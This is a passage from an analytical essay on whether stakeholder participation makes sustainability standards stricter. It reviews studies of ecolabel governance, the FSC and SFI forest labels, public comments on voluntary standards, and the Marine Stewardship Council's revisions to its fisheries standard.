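He then used regression to estimate how the score varied with each feature of an organisation while holding the others constant. For an organisation that would otherwise score the average of 0.54, his estimates imply a score of about 0.69 if an existing environmental group initiated it or provided most of its first funding, about 0.61 if it was a registered non-profit, and about 0.36 if it was private, meaning that no state owned, ran or mainly funded it. A non-profit founded by an environmental group is normally private too, so the three estimates together put its score only slightly above that of a public organisation that is neither a non-profit nor founded by such a group.

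Industry money made less difference than many critics would expect. Organisations that got more than half of their initial funding from a company or an industry association did not score significantly lower. Their estimated score was 0.50, compared with 0.54 for the others, but the margin of error runs from about 0.40 to 0.59, so the effect could still be substantial. They also did worse on the parts of the index that cover involving experts and having thorough checks and competent auditors. Van der Ven thought some of them might follow the more visible good practices while still requiring little of the firms they certify.

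Some organisations had both kinds of founder. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, for example, counts as both industry-funded and created by an environmental group. This combination is close to what people mean by a multi-stakeholder body, but the regression gives no separate estimate for it.

Van der Ven says that two organisations could follow procedural best practice equally well, but one could write a much less rigorous standard than the other. In the advice-line example, a body could consult nurses and patients, publish every draft, hire independent auditors and then allow 50 missed emergencies in 1,000. It would score higher on best practice than a body that met in private and allowed 5. Van der Ven argues, reasonably, that good procedure makes an empty standard less likely, but his data can't test this.

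The index is also partly circular as evidence about participation, because consulting interested parties earns points. An organisation that includes more people therefore gets a higher score even if they have no effect on the requirements.

### Two forest labels over eight years

Forestry research has come closer to examining the requirements themselves. McDermott, Cashore and Kanowski (2009) pointed out in *Setting the Bar* that most international research had compared the broad goals of forest policies and overlooked the specific settings that determine what a logger has to do.

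The two main American labels are the Forest Stewardship Council, which campaign groups started, and its rival, the industry association's Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) write in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* that many environmental groups turned to certification after governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. The Council grew out of that effort.

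Timber companies are also members of the Forest Stewardship Council, so it is not a campaign group's private label. It separates economic, environmental and social members into chambers and fixes each chamber's share of the vote in advance, so a hundred more companies could join the economic chamber without outvoting the other two. In the five-party example, adding parties on one side moved the result under majority voting, which gave each side a reason to recruit allies. Chambers remove that incentive. If a rule needs support from every chamber, each chamber can also block it, but no single member can.

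*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compares the Council's American standard with the Initiative's on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether the two labels were driving each other's requirements down or up. The paper finds that they often disagreed because they had different ideas of stringency, so it distinguishes three types.

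For logging near streams, scope is whether the standard covers the issue. Prescriptiveness is whether it sets a mandatory requirement, such as a strip of trees that loggers must leave standing, or only calls for the company to have a policy. The performance level is how wide the strip must be.

The two labels already covered a similar range of issues, and their scope hardly changed. The main addition was carbon emissions, which both added in 2010. Both labels became more prescriptive, but the Council's standard changed more, which widened the gap between them. The Council's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, whereas many of the Initiative's may have benefited them.

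Two standards with the same scope can differ in what they require. The Council required companies to survey for vulnerable species or assume that they were present. The Initiative required a programme to protect threatened and endangered species at known sites, so a company that did not look for these species had less to protect. The Council also prohibited turning forest into other kinds of land, with narrow exceptions, while the Initiative had no specific policy on this.

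Prescriptiveness is better evidence of stringency than a count of procedural rules, but a prescriptive rule can still set a low performance level. For example, a mandatory strip of trees can be too narrow to keep a stream clean. Judge-Lord and colleagues could compare most performance levels only in words, did not combine them into a total, and did not study auditing or enforcement.

On this evidence, a body that includes companies can write costlier requirements than a programme founded by industry, and can keep adding to them while the two compete for the same forests. This counts against the view that including companies lowers a standard to what they would have written for themselves. It doesn't show what the campaigners would have written alone. It also doesn't refute Fischer and Lyon's argument that a weaker rival holds a strict label back, because the Council's standard might have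 become stricter faster without a competitor. With only one pair of labels in one country, the comparison can't separate the effect of the chambers from that of the founders' aims.

### Three hundred environmental decisions

Public authorities make far more environmental decisions than there are ecolabels, and these decisions vary more in how much they involve outsiders. An agency can write a river plan on its own, hold a hearing on it, or let farmers, anglers and environmental groups draft it. *Learning in participatory environmental governance* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019) describes how a research group led by Jens Newig coded several hundred such decisions from 22 Western democracies.

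The researchers searched for case studies published up to 2014 and found more than 2,000 cases, of which 639 had enough detail to code. They drew 307 of these at random. Three trained raters independently read each case and scored it on 259 variables, most on a scale from 0 to 4. The raters met to correct mistakes but did not have to agree. The researchers then averaged the scores, giving more weight to those the raters were more confident in.

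The most important variable here is the environmental standard of the output, meaning what the final plan, permit or agreement aimed to achieve. Scores run from −4 to 4, where zero is what would have happened under business as usual, 4 is close to the best that anyone could have achieved with the knowledge of the time, and −4 is close to the worst. Unlike the ecolabel scores, this variable measures substantive ambition against a stated baseline, but each score depends on the raters' judgement of what would otherwise have happened.

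Participation has three parts in this research: how well participants represented the interests in the wider public, how intensively people communicated, and how much power participants had to develop and determine the decision. The table gives the 2019 estimates for 276 decisions, with trust, cooperation and other features held constant. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which the environmental standard rises when the feature rises by one standard deviation.

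| Feature of the process | Coefficient | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Power given to participants | 0.21 | yes |
| Intensity of communication | 0.07 | no |
| Representation of non-state interests | −0.10 | no |

The coefficient for power is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a decision at the median would be expected to move to about the 58th percentile when participants' power rises by one standard deviation. Trust and cooperation had coefficients of about the same size, and the model's features together explained about a third of the variation.

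*Pathways to Implementation* (2020), which applied a different statistical method to the same 307 cases, also found a generally positive effect, particularly where communication was intense and participants had power. In 2023 the group reported a fuller meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, covering 305 cases. All three parts of participation mattered, even after the researchers controlled for the lead agency's own goals, and power was the most stable predictor. Intense communication was associated with stronger provisions on conservation but not on environmental health. The three analyses draw on largely the same cases, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The role of representation evidently depends on how the researchers set up the model.

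The reasons why power matters most are less certain than the finding itself. One explanation is that an agency can ignore what it hears at a hearing, whereas participants who write the plan can put what they want into it, so their aims become decisive. The 2023 analysis fits this explanation, since participants' environmental stance was another strong predictor. Power may also change who takes part. Newig, Challies and colleagues (2017), in *The Environmental Performance of Participatory and Collaborative Governance*, note that environmental groups usually have little money and weigh the cost of taking part against their chance of influencing the result. People who expect their work to count may also try harder to find a solution that others can accept.

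Better learning does not seem to be the main reason. The 2019 analysis included measures of how well participants deliberated, how much they learned and how far new knowledge informed the decision. None of these significantly predicted the environmental standard once the researchers accounted for the rest of the process, and the coefficient for power fell only from 0.21 to 0.18. This fits poorly with the idea, associated with Hong and Page, that mixed groups do better mainly because they pool what they know.

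The power variable doesn't distinguish between voting rules, so the study doesn't test Underdal's argument about unanimity. Participants who could determine a plan may have decided by majority, by consensus or with the agency breaking deadlocks.

### How far a river plan resembles a standard

In both cases, people with conflicting interests, often including businesses that will bear the cost, negotiate a text that sets out what someone should do. The framework behind the database covers rule-making as well as planning and licensing, so some of its reasoning should also apply to standard-setting.

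But a plan or permit usually concerns one place. The participants may drink the water or work at the factory, and they can often see whether the result suits them. A standard applies to many firms in many places, and most of the people it protects never hear about the committee that writes it. The slow, technical drafting favours organisations that can pay staff to attend. Firms that dislike a voluntary label can also sometimes choose another, which they can't do with a public decision about a local river.

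Less participation in the database also generally means that a public agency decides alone, so the results concern what happens when an agency shares its power. The alternative to a mixed committee writing a standard may instead be an industry association writing its own rules, and the database provides little evidence about that choice.

Among the standards described so far, a harmonised standard is the closest match, because a public authority reviews it and the law binds firms whether or not they follow it. But the committee doesn't take over an agency's power to decide what the law requires, and company employees may do much of the drafting. The finding about delegated power is only weak evidence that the same result would follow when the power goes mainly to the firms that have to comply.

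### Does participation cause the difference?

All these studies except the forest comparison look at each scheme or decision only once. They show that some kinds of participation are associated with stronger rules, but the same pattern could appear even if participation had no effect on the rules.

Suppose that 100 people each found a label, and that half want strict rules and half want lax ones. The strict founders all write standards that rate 8 out of 10 for strictness, and the lax founders all write standards that rate 4, regardless of who else takes part. Strict founders like working with campaign groups, so 40 of the 50 invite one, compared with only 10 of the 50 lax founders. The labels with a campaign group will then average 7.2 and those without will average 4.8. A researcher who compared them would find a difference of 2.4 points, even though the campaign groups had no influence.

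Sponsors choose their members, and campaign groups choose which bodies to join. Environmental groups joined forest certification because they wanted stricter forestry, so their aims may explain both the Forest Stewardship Council's structure and its requirements. Newig and colleagues add that people tend to stay away from a process when they expect more powerful participants to manipulate it. Campaigners may therefore be more likely to join bodies that already looked likely to produce worthwhile results.

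The opposite bias is possible too, because people also stay away when they think others already represent their concerns. Campaigners may therefore skip a strict agency and concentrate on a lax one. A study would then find campaigners where the rules are weak and could underestimate how much good they did.

Statistical controls can account only for what researchers can measure. The 2023 meta-analysis deserves more weight than a plain correlation because it controlled for the agency's goals, the most obvious rival explanation. Van der Ven had no measure of founders' motives, but he checked whether newer organisations scored higher, as they might if they had adopted features such as non-profit status to comply with the guidelines. He reported no such relationship, although his fullest model shows a weak one. Either way, the check can't show whether founders who already wanted a rigorous label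 were the ones who sought out environmental groups.

Published cases are also a selected sample. The 307 cases were drawn at random from 639, so they represent those 639, but most environmental decisions never become case studies. This distorts the estimate if publication depends on the combination of participation and results. For example, researchers who study participation may write up its successes more readily than its failures, while few people write about an ordinary permit that an agency issued alone and that worked well. The literature would then make participation look better than it is.

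Participants who got on well may also have overestimated how much their plan helped the environment, and some case studies may rely on their view. Newig and colleagues acknowledge this halo effect but don't think it distorts their results much, since most case-study authors assessed the text of the agreement themselves instead of just repeating what participants told them. The effect could still explain some of the association with trust and cooperation. It explains the association with delegated power less convincingly, because a rater can often judge how much power was delegated from the formal design of the process.

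The forest study avoids some of these problems by following the same two labels over time. If a founder's aims stay constant, they can't by themselves explain why requirements rose in a particular year, though they can explain why one label's requirements kept rising faster than the other's. A stronger test would follow many standard-setting bodies before and after they admitted a new kind of member, and compare them with similar bodies that did not.

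## What happened to 7,945 public comments on sustainability standards

Standards bodies rarely offer a clean before-and-after comparison, but many publish the comments they receive on a draft, so a researcher can check whether the next version made the changes each commenter requested. *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (van der Ven, 2022) does this for eight public comment periods. Commenters asked for weaker rules more often than for stronger ones, and requests for weaker rules succeeded about three and a half times as often as requests for stronger ones.

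Six organisations ran the eight consultations. Industry associations launched some of these organisations, while others have multi-stakeholder roots.

| Standard-setter | Subject | Year | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Agriculture Network | Farms and cattle | 2013 | 6,844 |
| Better Cotton Initiative | Cotton | 2016 | 352 |
| Aluminium Stewardship Initiative | Tracing aluminium through the supply chain | 2016 | 227 |
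| Alliance for Water Stewardship | Water use | 2019 | 211 |
| Aquaculture Stewardship Council | Farmed pangasius, salmon and trout (three consultations) | 2017 | 187 |
| Responsible Jewellery Council | Jewellery | 2017 | 124 |

### Matching comments to changes

Two research assistants read the comments and recorded who sent each one and its purpose. They sorted the purposes into seven categories: weakening the standard, strengthening it, clarifying it, adapting it to a region, asking a question, expressing satisfaction with the text, and anything else. For example, they counted "This criteria should not be critical for compliance" as weakening. To check their consistency, both assistants coded the same 794 comments. Their agreement scored 0.81, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

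The assistants then looked at the next version of the standard. They recorded a change if the section the comment addressed had tracked edits, language that matched the comment, or both. Language counted as a match only if it was identical to the comment or kept its whole meaning. Researchers who study American regulation use much the same method, as Xie describes in *Using Comments as Data for Research*.

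A match doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, because the drafters may have already planned it. Van der Ven accepts this and treats the matches as correlations. He also notes that broad comments are hard to match to particular edits, so the study may understate their influence. If campaigners tend to write about broad priorities and companies about particular clauses, the count may omit some successful requests to strengthen the standards.

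The study also counts comments rather than changes to the standard. If thirty farmers ask the drafters to delete the same clause and they do, the study may record thirty successful weakening comments, although the standard has lost only one clause.

### More weakening requests, and more success

Most comments had no visible effect. Of the 7,945, only 619, or 7.8%, preceded a matching change.

| Aim of the comment | Comments | Matched to a change | Success rate |
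|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken | 845 | 240 | 28.4% |
| Clarify | 1,799 | 256 | 14.2% |
| Strengthen | 519 | 42 | 8.1% |
| Adapt to a region | 328 | 15 | 4.6% |
| Ask a question | 456 | 13 | 2.9% |
| Express satisfaction | 3,201 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Anything else | 797 | 49 | 6.1% |

The totals here differ from some of the published ones because the study's table of success rates appears to leave successful comments out of its totals. The table lists 605 weakening comments and 477 strengthening ones. Adding the successful comments gives 845 and 519, which fit the published percentages and agree with the study's breakdown by author.

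Successful weakening comments outnumbered successful strengthening comments by 240 to 42, a ratio of 5.7. This is because there were 1.6 times as many weakening comments overall, and each was 3.5 times as likely to succeed (1.6 × 3.5 is about 5.7).

Success rates therefore mattered more than volume. If strengthening comments had succeeded as often as weakening ones, about 147 of them would have led to changes, and the ratio would have fallen to 1.6. If people had instead submitted equal numbers of each and the success rates had not changed, the ratio would still have been 3.5. At a success rate of 8.1%, campaigners would have needed to submit nearly 3,000 strengthening comments to get 240 accepted.

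Recruiting more campaigners to balance participation may increase the number of strengthening comments, but it won't close most of the gap unless drafters also become more willing to accept those comments.

### Who wanted weaker rules

Industry wrote about two-thirds of the comments whose authors the assistants could classify. Van der Ven puts the share at 66%, though the counts in his table give 64%. The remaining 40% of all comments were anonymous or had no clear affiliation, and they strongly affect the result.

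| Author | Weakening comments | Strengthening comments | Weakening per strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and industry associations | 273 | 160 | 1.7 |
| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 80 | 122 | 0.7 |
| Other identified authors | 58 | 74 | 0.8 |
| Anonymous or unclear | 434 | 163 | 2.7 |

Identified companies and industry associations leaned towards weaker rules, while other named commenters leaned slightly towards stronger ones. But more than half of the comments asking for weaker rules came from people whose affiliation is unknown. Without those comments, requests for weaker rules outnumber requests for stronger ones by only 411 to 356. Companies may have sent many of the anonymous comments, but so may farmers' cooperatives or auditors, and the data don't show who did.

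Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2025) studied grants from American companies to non-profits that took part in federal rulemaking in *Hall of Mirrors*. The grants are legal but hard to trace, so officials may mistake a non-profit's comment for an independent opinion when a company with the same interest has funded the non-profit. A researcher who sorts comments by type of author could make the same mistake.

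Commenters can also ask for a stronger standard for reasons other than protection. In the jewellery consultation, one industry commenter wanted to strengthen new criteria that would prohibit buying from unregistered artisanal miners. Van der Ven suspects the aim was to raise costs for smaller competitors.

### What changed a comment's chances

Raw success rates can mislead if, for example, one consultation attracted many weakening comments and also led to many changes of every kind. Van der Ven therefore used a regression that gives each consultation its own general rate of change. It estimates how a comment's aim and author affect its odds of success, meaning the chance of a change divided by the chance of no change.

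Aiming to weaken a standard multiplied a comment's odds of success by about 8, enough to raise a 5% chance to about 30%.

That figure compares weakening comments with all other comments, but about 45% of the others only expressed satisfaction with the text and requested no change. A fairer comparison is with strengthening comments, and weakening comments still have a large advantage over these, with odds about 4.5 times as high in the raw counts.

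Industry comments had less than half the odds of comments from anonymous authors and others outside the model's named groups. Expressions of satisfaction may explain much of this gap, which seems to contradict the idea that companies dominate consultations. Companies expressed satisfaction in 55% of their comments and NGOs in 7%, and none of the regressions separates these comments from requests. The result is therefore poor evidence that drafters resist companies.

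The study reports one exception. When industry asked for weakening, its odds of success were almost twice those of other commenters who asked for the same thing. However, the published figures are hard to reconcile. Adding an effect as large and precise as the one in the table should noticeably improve the regression's fit to the data, but it hardly changes the fit, and a standard test based on the fit would not find the effect significant. The table may contain an error, so the exception should carry little weight until someone reanalyses the data.

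Comments from small and medium-sized firms had roughly twice the odds of leading to a change as other comments did. Van der Ven had expected the opposite, because small firms seldom have staff to spare for reading drafts. Many standard-setters have tried to include small firms, and he thinks some of those efforts have worked. But 51% of the small firms' successful comments asked for weaker rules, and only 2% asked for stronger ones.

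This suggests that fairer participation may not produce stricter standards. A small farm may have good reason to object to paperwork that a plantation could handle easily, and a body that listens to the farm will be fairer but may adopt a less demanding standard. In the bargaining example, too, the newcomer who would struggle to comply lowered the limit on how strict the standard could be.

### Industry schemes and mixed schemes

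In a follow-up, *A comparison of stakeholder engagement practices in voluntary sustainability standards*, van der Ven (2024) used the same comments to compare industry-sponsored schemes with multi-stakeholder ones. Businesses or industry associations founded the industry-sponsored schemes and provided most of their initial funding. Multi-stakeholder schemes began as collaborations, mainly between industry and NGOs.

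The follow-up found no sign that weakening comments succeeded less often in mixed bodies than in industry bodies, as we would expect if mixed bodies protected their standards better. In both kinds of scheme, comments that sought to weaken or clarify the rules were more likely to succeed than others, and who had founded the scheme was a poor predictor of which comments would be influential.

The founders did affect who commented. In a summary for the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, van der Ven says that industry-sponsored schemes averaged 16–31% more industry comments. In both kinds of scheme, the groups that had originally helped design the system wrote a disproportionate number of the comments, so a narrower group of people shaped the text than one would expect from an open invitation.

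The follow-up reuses the 7,945 comments, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also compares only six organisations, so other differences, such as those between a cotton standard and a jewellery standard, could easily hide a real difference between mixed and industry-run schemes.

An older study of a different standard also suggests that who submits a comment matters less than one might expect. In *Stakeholders' Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, Balzarova and Castka (2012) analysed comments on ISO 26000, an international standard on social responsibility, and found no significant differences between groups in the proportion accepted. They still judged industry the most influential group because it submitted so many comments.

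### Do the comments show dilution?

A 2013 consultation by the Sustainable Agriculture Network received 86% of the comments, so the totals mostly reflect that consultation. Still, weakening comments had the highest success rate of any kind in five of the six organisations. The exception was the Aquaculture Stewardship Council, although the paper's conclusion describes the trend as consistent across every consultation. The seven smaller consultations received only 1,101 comments between them, and no consultation made changes in response to more than 13% of its comments. At most about 140 comments therefore succeeded in the smaller consultations, which is not many to divide among five organisations and seven aims.

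More fundamentally, the comments can show dilution only relative to a published draft. Van der Ven did not score the stringency of whole standards, so the study can't show which ones ended up weaker than the editions they replaced.

Drafters may also make their first draft stricter to allow for cuts. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, a study of American regulation, raises the possibility that agencies "over-propose", publishing stricter rules than they want so that they can appear responsive when people complain. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, consider the same explanation for air-pollution rules. If standards bodies do this, many of the comments that succeed in weakening a draft only bring it back to what the drafters wanted. Nobody seems to have established how often this happens.

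Informal lobbying could push the error the other way. A company that persuades the drafters to leave out a costly requirement before publication has no need to comment on it. The record would then show no request to weaken the standard and no loss of stringency, even though the company had gained more than it could have hoped to through comments. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* reports that Wagner and colleagues found that regulated firms dominated the informal meetings on ninety American air-pollution rules. The firms also wrote most of the detailed comments, while public interest groups filed only a few general ones.

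Wagner and colleagues suggest that a company that has already argued about the main decisions in these early meetings might use the comment period to weaken details. An organisation that arrives later may object to the basic approach, which the agency can't easily change without starting another round of comments. Some weakening requests may therefore succeed because they are narrow and come at the right time, rather than because drafters prefer weaker rules.

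Some weakening is also harmless or even useful. If a draft farm standard required monthly soil tests in a region with no laboratory, deleting the requirement would count as weakening, but the farms could never have met it. Doubling the permitted amount of a toxic pesticide would count as weakening too. Van der Ven says many of the requests concerned criteria that commenters thought too costly or time-consuming, a description that could fit either case.

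The coding also combines procedural and substantive stringency, so a request for better records of tree planting and a request for more trees would both count as strengthening. The study doesn't show how many of the 240 successful weakening comments reduced paperwork and how many allowed more harm.

Du (2026), in *Comments that Count*, examined comment letters to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about corporate governance. Letters from listed companies were more likely than others to lead to changes in the direction they wanted, particularly when they favoured managers. When the Commission published a final rule that cited such a letter and moved in the managers' favour, the company's share price tended to fall relative to what overall market movements would predict. The fall suggests that investors expected the change to do damage, rather than just remove an unworkable clause. Sustainability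 standards have no share price to measure such damage, but researchers could track the pollution or injuries that a deleted clause was supposed to prevent.

Given these limitations, the study supports only the finding that once a draft is public, people who want it weaker are much more likely to succeed than people who want it stronger. This is narrower than the study's conclusion that public comment periods may make standards less demanding. It is reasonable evidence of a bias at the comment stage, but it doesn't show that the whole process weakens the standard. Campaigners may have had most of their influence while the draft was being written, and any strict clauses they won then would become targets for later comments.

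### Comments on government rules

Studies of government rules give a more divided picture. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American federal rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the commenters. In van der Ven's data, the aim of the comment mattered more than who submitted it.

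Shapiro found that requests to weaken rules had a much smaller advantage in American rulemaking. He studied 12 major rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million, and divided the comments on them into 708 issues. The agencies disagreed with 59% of the requests for less stringency and 65% of the requests for more. If they accepted the rest, requests to weaken a rule succeeded about 1.2 times as often as requests to strengthen one, compared with 3.5 times as often in the sustainability standards.

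Part of the difference may arise because Shapiro counted issues while van der Ven counted comments. Another likely reason is that a voluntary standard, unlike an agency's rule, has to attract firms. Van der Ven notes that many standards bodies depend on fees from companies that use their logos.

Canadian evidence is more favorable to wide participation. In *Does business influence government regulations?*, Beaulieu-Guay, Tremblay-Faulkner and Montpetit (2021) used records of whom Canadian regulators consulted when assessing the effects of proposed changes. The more varied the participants were, the more stringent the revised regulations were. But regulators may have consulted more widely when they already planned ambitious changes, as may also be true of the environmental decisions that Newig's group coded.

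Business often won some reduction in stringency on changes likely to have high economic stakes, but Beaulieu-Guay and colleagues found that these reductions depended on there being few participants who expressed opposing views. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found something similar in the White House's review of more than 1,500 American regulations. Rules were more likely to change during review when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

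Van der Ven analyzed each comment separately, so the regressions can't show whether a request to weaken a requirement fails more often when somebody objects to it. This is worth testing with the same data, because campaigners can't comment on every clause. If objections do make these requests more likely to fail, a small group would do better to defend the few requirements that prevent the most harm than to propose new ones, which drafters accept only 8.1% of the time.

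## The Marine Stewardship Council: its rules, its certificates and the fish stocks

Comment records end when the next version of a standard comes out, but there is later evidence for the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies wild fisheries. The MSC publishes its drafts, outsiders can formally object when a certifier decides to pass a fishery, and scientists estimate the size of many of the fish stocks.

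Critics who call the MSC weak may mean that its standard has become less demanding, that certifiers interpret the standard leniently, or that certified stocks are in poor condition. Each claim needs its own evidence, because certifiers can be lenient even when the standard is strict, and stocks can be healthy even in fisheries certified under a lax one.

### Who decides and who pays

A board of at most nine trustees now governs the scheme that WWF and Unilever founded, according to the MSC. In 2019 the board had 15 members, who came from the fishing industry, universities, campaign groups, retailers and other fields (MSC, 2019). An earlier rule reserved two seats each for industry, conservation, the market and marine science, according to SeafoodSource's *MSC grows its multi-stakeholder board with five new members*. Trustees serve in a personal capacity, so a seafood executive on the board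 doesn't formally speak for her company.

Open Charities' *Marine Stewardship Council* (2025) describes two other bodies that advise the board. The Technical Advisory Board has up to 15 scientists and technical experts, who advise on setting and reviewing the standards. The Stakeholder Advisory Council has up to 17 members, including people from the seafood industry, conservation groups, the market and universities. In 2019 its two co-chairs also sat on the main board. One was a vice-president of the fishing company Trident Seafoods, and the other directed international fisheries work at the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation that campaigns on conservation.

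Conservation groups have much less formal power in the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) than in the Forest Stewardship Council, where environmental members vote in a chamber of their own. They can advise, persuade and sometimes sit on the board, but the MSC's advisory council can't block a text. Their main threat is to tell shoppers that the label means little.

A fishery that wants the MSC label hires and pays an accredited certifier, not the MSC, to assess it and then audit it every year. The MSC earns money by licensing its logo to companies that sell the fish. Certifiers and the MSC therefore both have a financial reason to want more fisheries in the scheme, although the MSC would also lose income if buyers stopped trusting the logo.

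### How a fishery passes with weak scores

The standard's three principles cover the health of the fish stock, the effects of fishing on other species and habitats, and the quality of management. The certifier scores the fishery on every performance indicator under each principle. The MSC defines 60 as the minimum acceptable score, 80 as global best practice and 100 as state of the art.

To be certified, a fishery must score at least 60 on every indicator and average at least 80 on every principle. For each indicator below 80, the fishery receives a condition requiring it to reach 80 before its next assessment, typically within five years.

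Suppose a fishery has 20 indicators, all with equal weight. The scores here are invented.

| Principle | Scores | Average | Scores below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish stock | 60, 75, 85, 90, 90 | 80 | 2 |
| Other species and habitats | 60, 60, 65, 70, 75, 90, 90, 95, 95, 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Management | 70, 80, 85, 95, 95 | 85 | 1 |

This fishery passes with eight of its 20 scores below best practice. It could offset a poor record on seabirds and sharks with careful work on the seabed. It would fail if one of the 60s were a 55, however good its other scores were. It would also fail if one of the 90s for other species and habitats were an 85, because that average would drop to 79.5. A certifier's judgement on a single indicator can therefore decide whether a borderline fishery gets the label.

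The MSC could make certification easier without changing the score thresholds of 60 and 80, by relaxing what a fishery must do to score 80 or by allowing more time to meet conditions. Conservation groups complained about both during the last full review.

### What happened to the text between 2018 and 2026

That review began in 2018 and led to version 3 of the standard, which replaced version 2.01. The MSC said that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed. Shortly before the board decided, eight organisations, including the scheme's co-founder WWF, wrote that the proposed text would tarnish the MSC's reputation, according to SeafoodSource's *Array of NGOs claim proposed MSC standards would tarnish its reputation*.

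The groups wanted the MSC to keep its proposed levels of independent observation, by observers or cameras that record what a boat catches. They wanted a ban on shark finning (cutting off the fins and throwing the rest of the animal back) with no loopholes, and less discretion for certifiers. They also wanted faster progress on harvest strategies, which are agreed plans for adjusting the catch as a stock grows or shrinks. A Pew manager said the draft strengthened these requirements in places but doubled the time allowed to put them into effect. The groups pointed to tuna fisheries that still hadn't met conditions set as early as 2007.

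The MSC replied that several signatories had shaped the proposals from the start, and that no review could satisfy conflicting demands. It published version 3 in October 2022.

In May 2023 Make Stewardship Count, a coalition of more than 90 conservation organisations and experts, published traffic-light scorecards on the Marine Stewardship Council's revised standard. Most of the ratings were red or yellow, but the coalition's *Seafood Eco-Label MSC's Revised Standard* (2023) also reported real improvements. The revised standard would require certified fisheries to have a policy of landing sharks with their fins attached, without exceptions, and it strengthened the requirements on endangered, threatened and protected species.

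The coalition also listed loopholes. The definition of protected species excluded those that the International Union for Conservation of Nature classes as "vulnerable", and certifiers could change the classification of some others. Early drafts specified levels of independent observation for most fisheries, but the final text kept them only for fisheries on the high seas, outside national waters. The coalition warned that without monitoring, the rule on shark fins could have no practical effect.

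The coalition graded the MSC against the coalition's own demands, so a red light doesn't mean that a rule became weaker than in version 2.01. The coalition's statements about the drafts are better evidence of dilution, because other people can check them. On marine mammals, the groups' earlier letter supports the coalition's account. WWF had welcomed a proposal to stop certifying fisheries that chase or harass marine mammals. After publication, a consultant in the coalition said that the MSC had decided to keep certifying fisheries that intentionally harass and kill them. She said that this change and the cut in monitoring came between the last draft and the final text, when stakeholders had only one chance to give feedback.

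Compared with its own drafts, then, version 3 was diluted on at least two subjects. Compared with version 2.01, it was stricter on several.

#### The delay

From May 2023, new fisheries had to use version 3, and the MSC gave every certified fishery until 1 November 2028 to complete a reassessment against it. Fishing companies and certifiers then tried version 3 and complained about it.

SeafoodSource's *Problems with Marine Stewardship Council's Version 3.0 standard forces delay in implementation* describes the complaints of Steve Devitt, who represented five certified fisheries in eastern Canada. One previously certified Canadian fishery had failed a test run. Devitt objected especially to a rule requiring fisheries to show that damage from lost fishing gear was "demonstrably absent". He said nobody knew how to prove that a lost net does no harm.

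At the end of January 2024, the MSC gave fisheries two more years to adopt version 3 of its standard. New fisheries could keep using version 2.01 until February 2026, and certified ones could move to version 3 as late as November 2030. Jay Lugar, the MSC's head of fisheries, admitted that the MSC had released version 3 without "hardcore" testing on real fisheries. He also said he didn't want fisheries to leave the program out of frustration.

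Devitt makes a good point about lost gear, since a rule that nobody can meet protects nothing. His complaint about the failed test run is weaker. He thought it would look bad if a fishery's score fell when the fishery had changed nothing, but a stricter standard is bound to fail some fisheries that passed the old one.

Conservation groups criticised the delay, and a member of their coalition said in SeafoodSource's *Marine Stewardship Council fisheries head Jay Lugar clarifies revision process* that the MSC was "caving to industry pressure". Lugar answered that the coming amendments would rephrase terms without changing the standard's expected results. He also said that the revision was not a full review and so would not follow the process that ISEAL requires for one. The MSC had learned of the problems through workshops and conversations with industry and certifiers, and its board had approved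 the pause. A count of public comments like van der Ven's would not capture most of these exchanges and decisions.

#### From rephrasing to a new version

The MSC issued version 3.1 of its Fisheries Standard, with technical changes, in mid-2024. In the announcement, the MSC (2024) also promised a wider review, with public consultation on any change to the required level of performance. One reason was that fisheries couldn't always supply the data needed for version 3. ECO Magazine's *MSC Moves Ahead with Plan for Updated Version of Fisheries Standard* reported that government agencies might not have the data either.

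By July 2025 the MSC was saying that the revisions might change the level of performance a fishery needed. It had also moved publication from July 2026 to early 2027. Version 4, which will contain the revisions, is now scheduled for September 2027, according to MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions*.

The main consultation opened on 8 October 2026, with a closing date of 8 December. In *MSC seeks feedback on fisheries standards*, Strong (2026) reports that the MSC developed the proposals with certifiers' assessors, fisheries representatives and environmental groups, and that three panels worked on them. The MSC explains each proposed change on protected species and monitoring separately. Some would tighten the requirements and others would loosen them.

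| Subject | Version 3 | Proposal for version 4 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of protected species | Fishing must let the population recover to at least 50% of its natural level within three generations or 100 years, whichever is shorter | Fishing must not hinder recovery | Looser |
| Mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians | All treated like protected species | Treated as protected only if their conservation status or an official list justifies it | Looser |
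| Deaths that nobody observes, such as from stress after escaping a net | Assessors must put a number on them | Assessors must consider them | Looser |
| Small accidental catches | Assessors could class some as negligible, such as fish making up under 2% of the catch | Assessors must consider every species caught | Stricter |
| Managing effects on protected species, for a score of 80 | A partial strategy | A full strategy | Stricter |

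The proposal on recovery matters most for substantive stringency, because it replaces a 50% threshold with the phrase "not hindering recovery". The MSC explains that fishery managers seldom use the threshold, so assessors had little data to judge it by, and well-managed fisheries were failing. That is a serious reason, but the new wording is easier to satisfy partly because it is harder to disprove. For example, a whale population that grows by 1% a year with the fishery and would grow by 3% without it is recovering, but assessors could disagree about whether the fishery hinders that recovery.

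Requiring a full management strategy mainly makes the standard's procedural rules stricter. Ending the exemption for small catches goes further, since even a few deaths a year can harm a slow-breeding species such as a whale.

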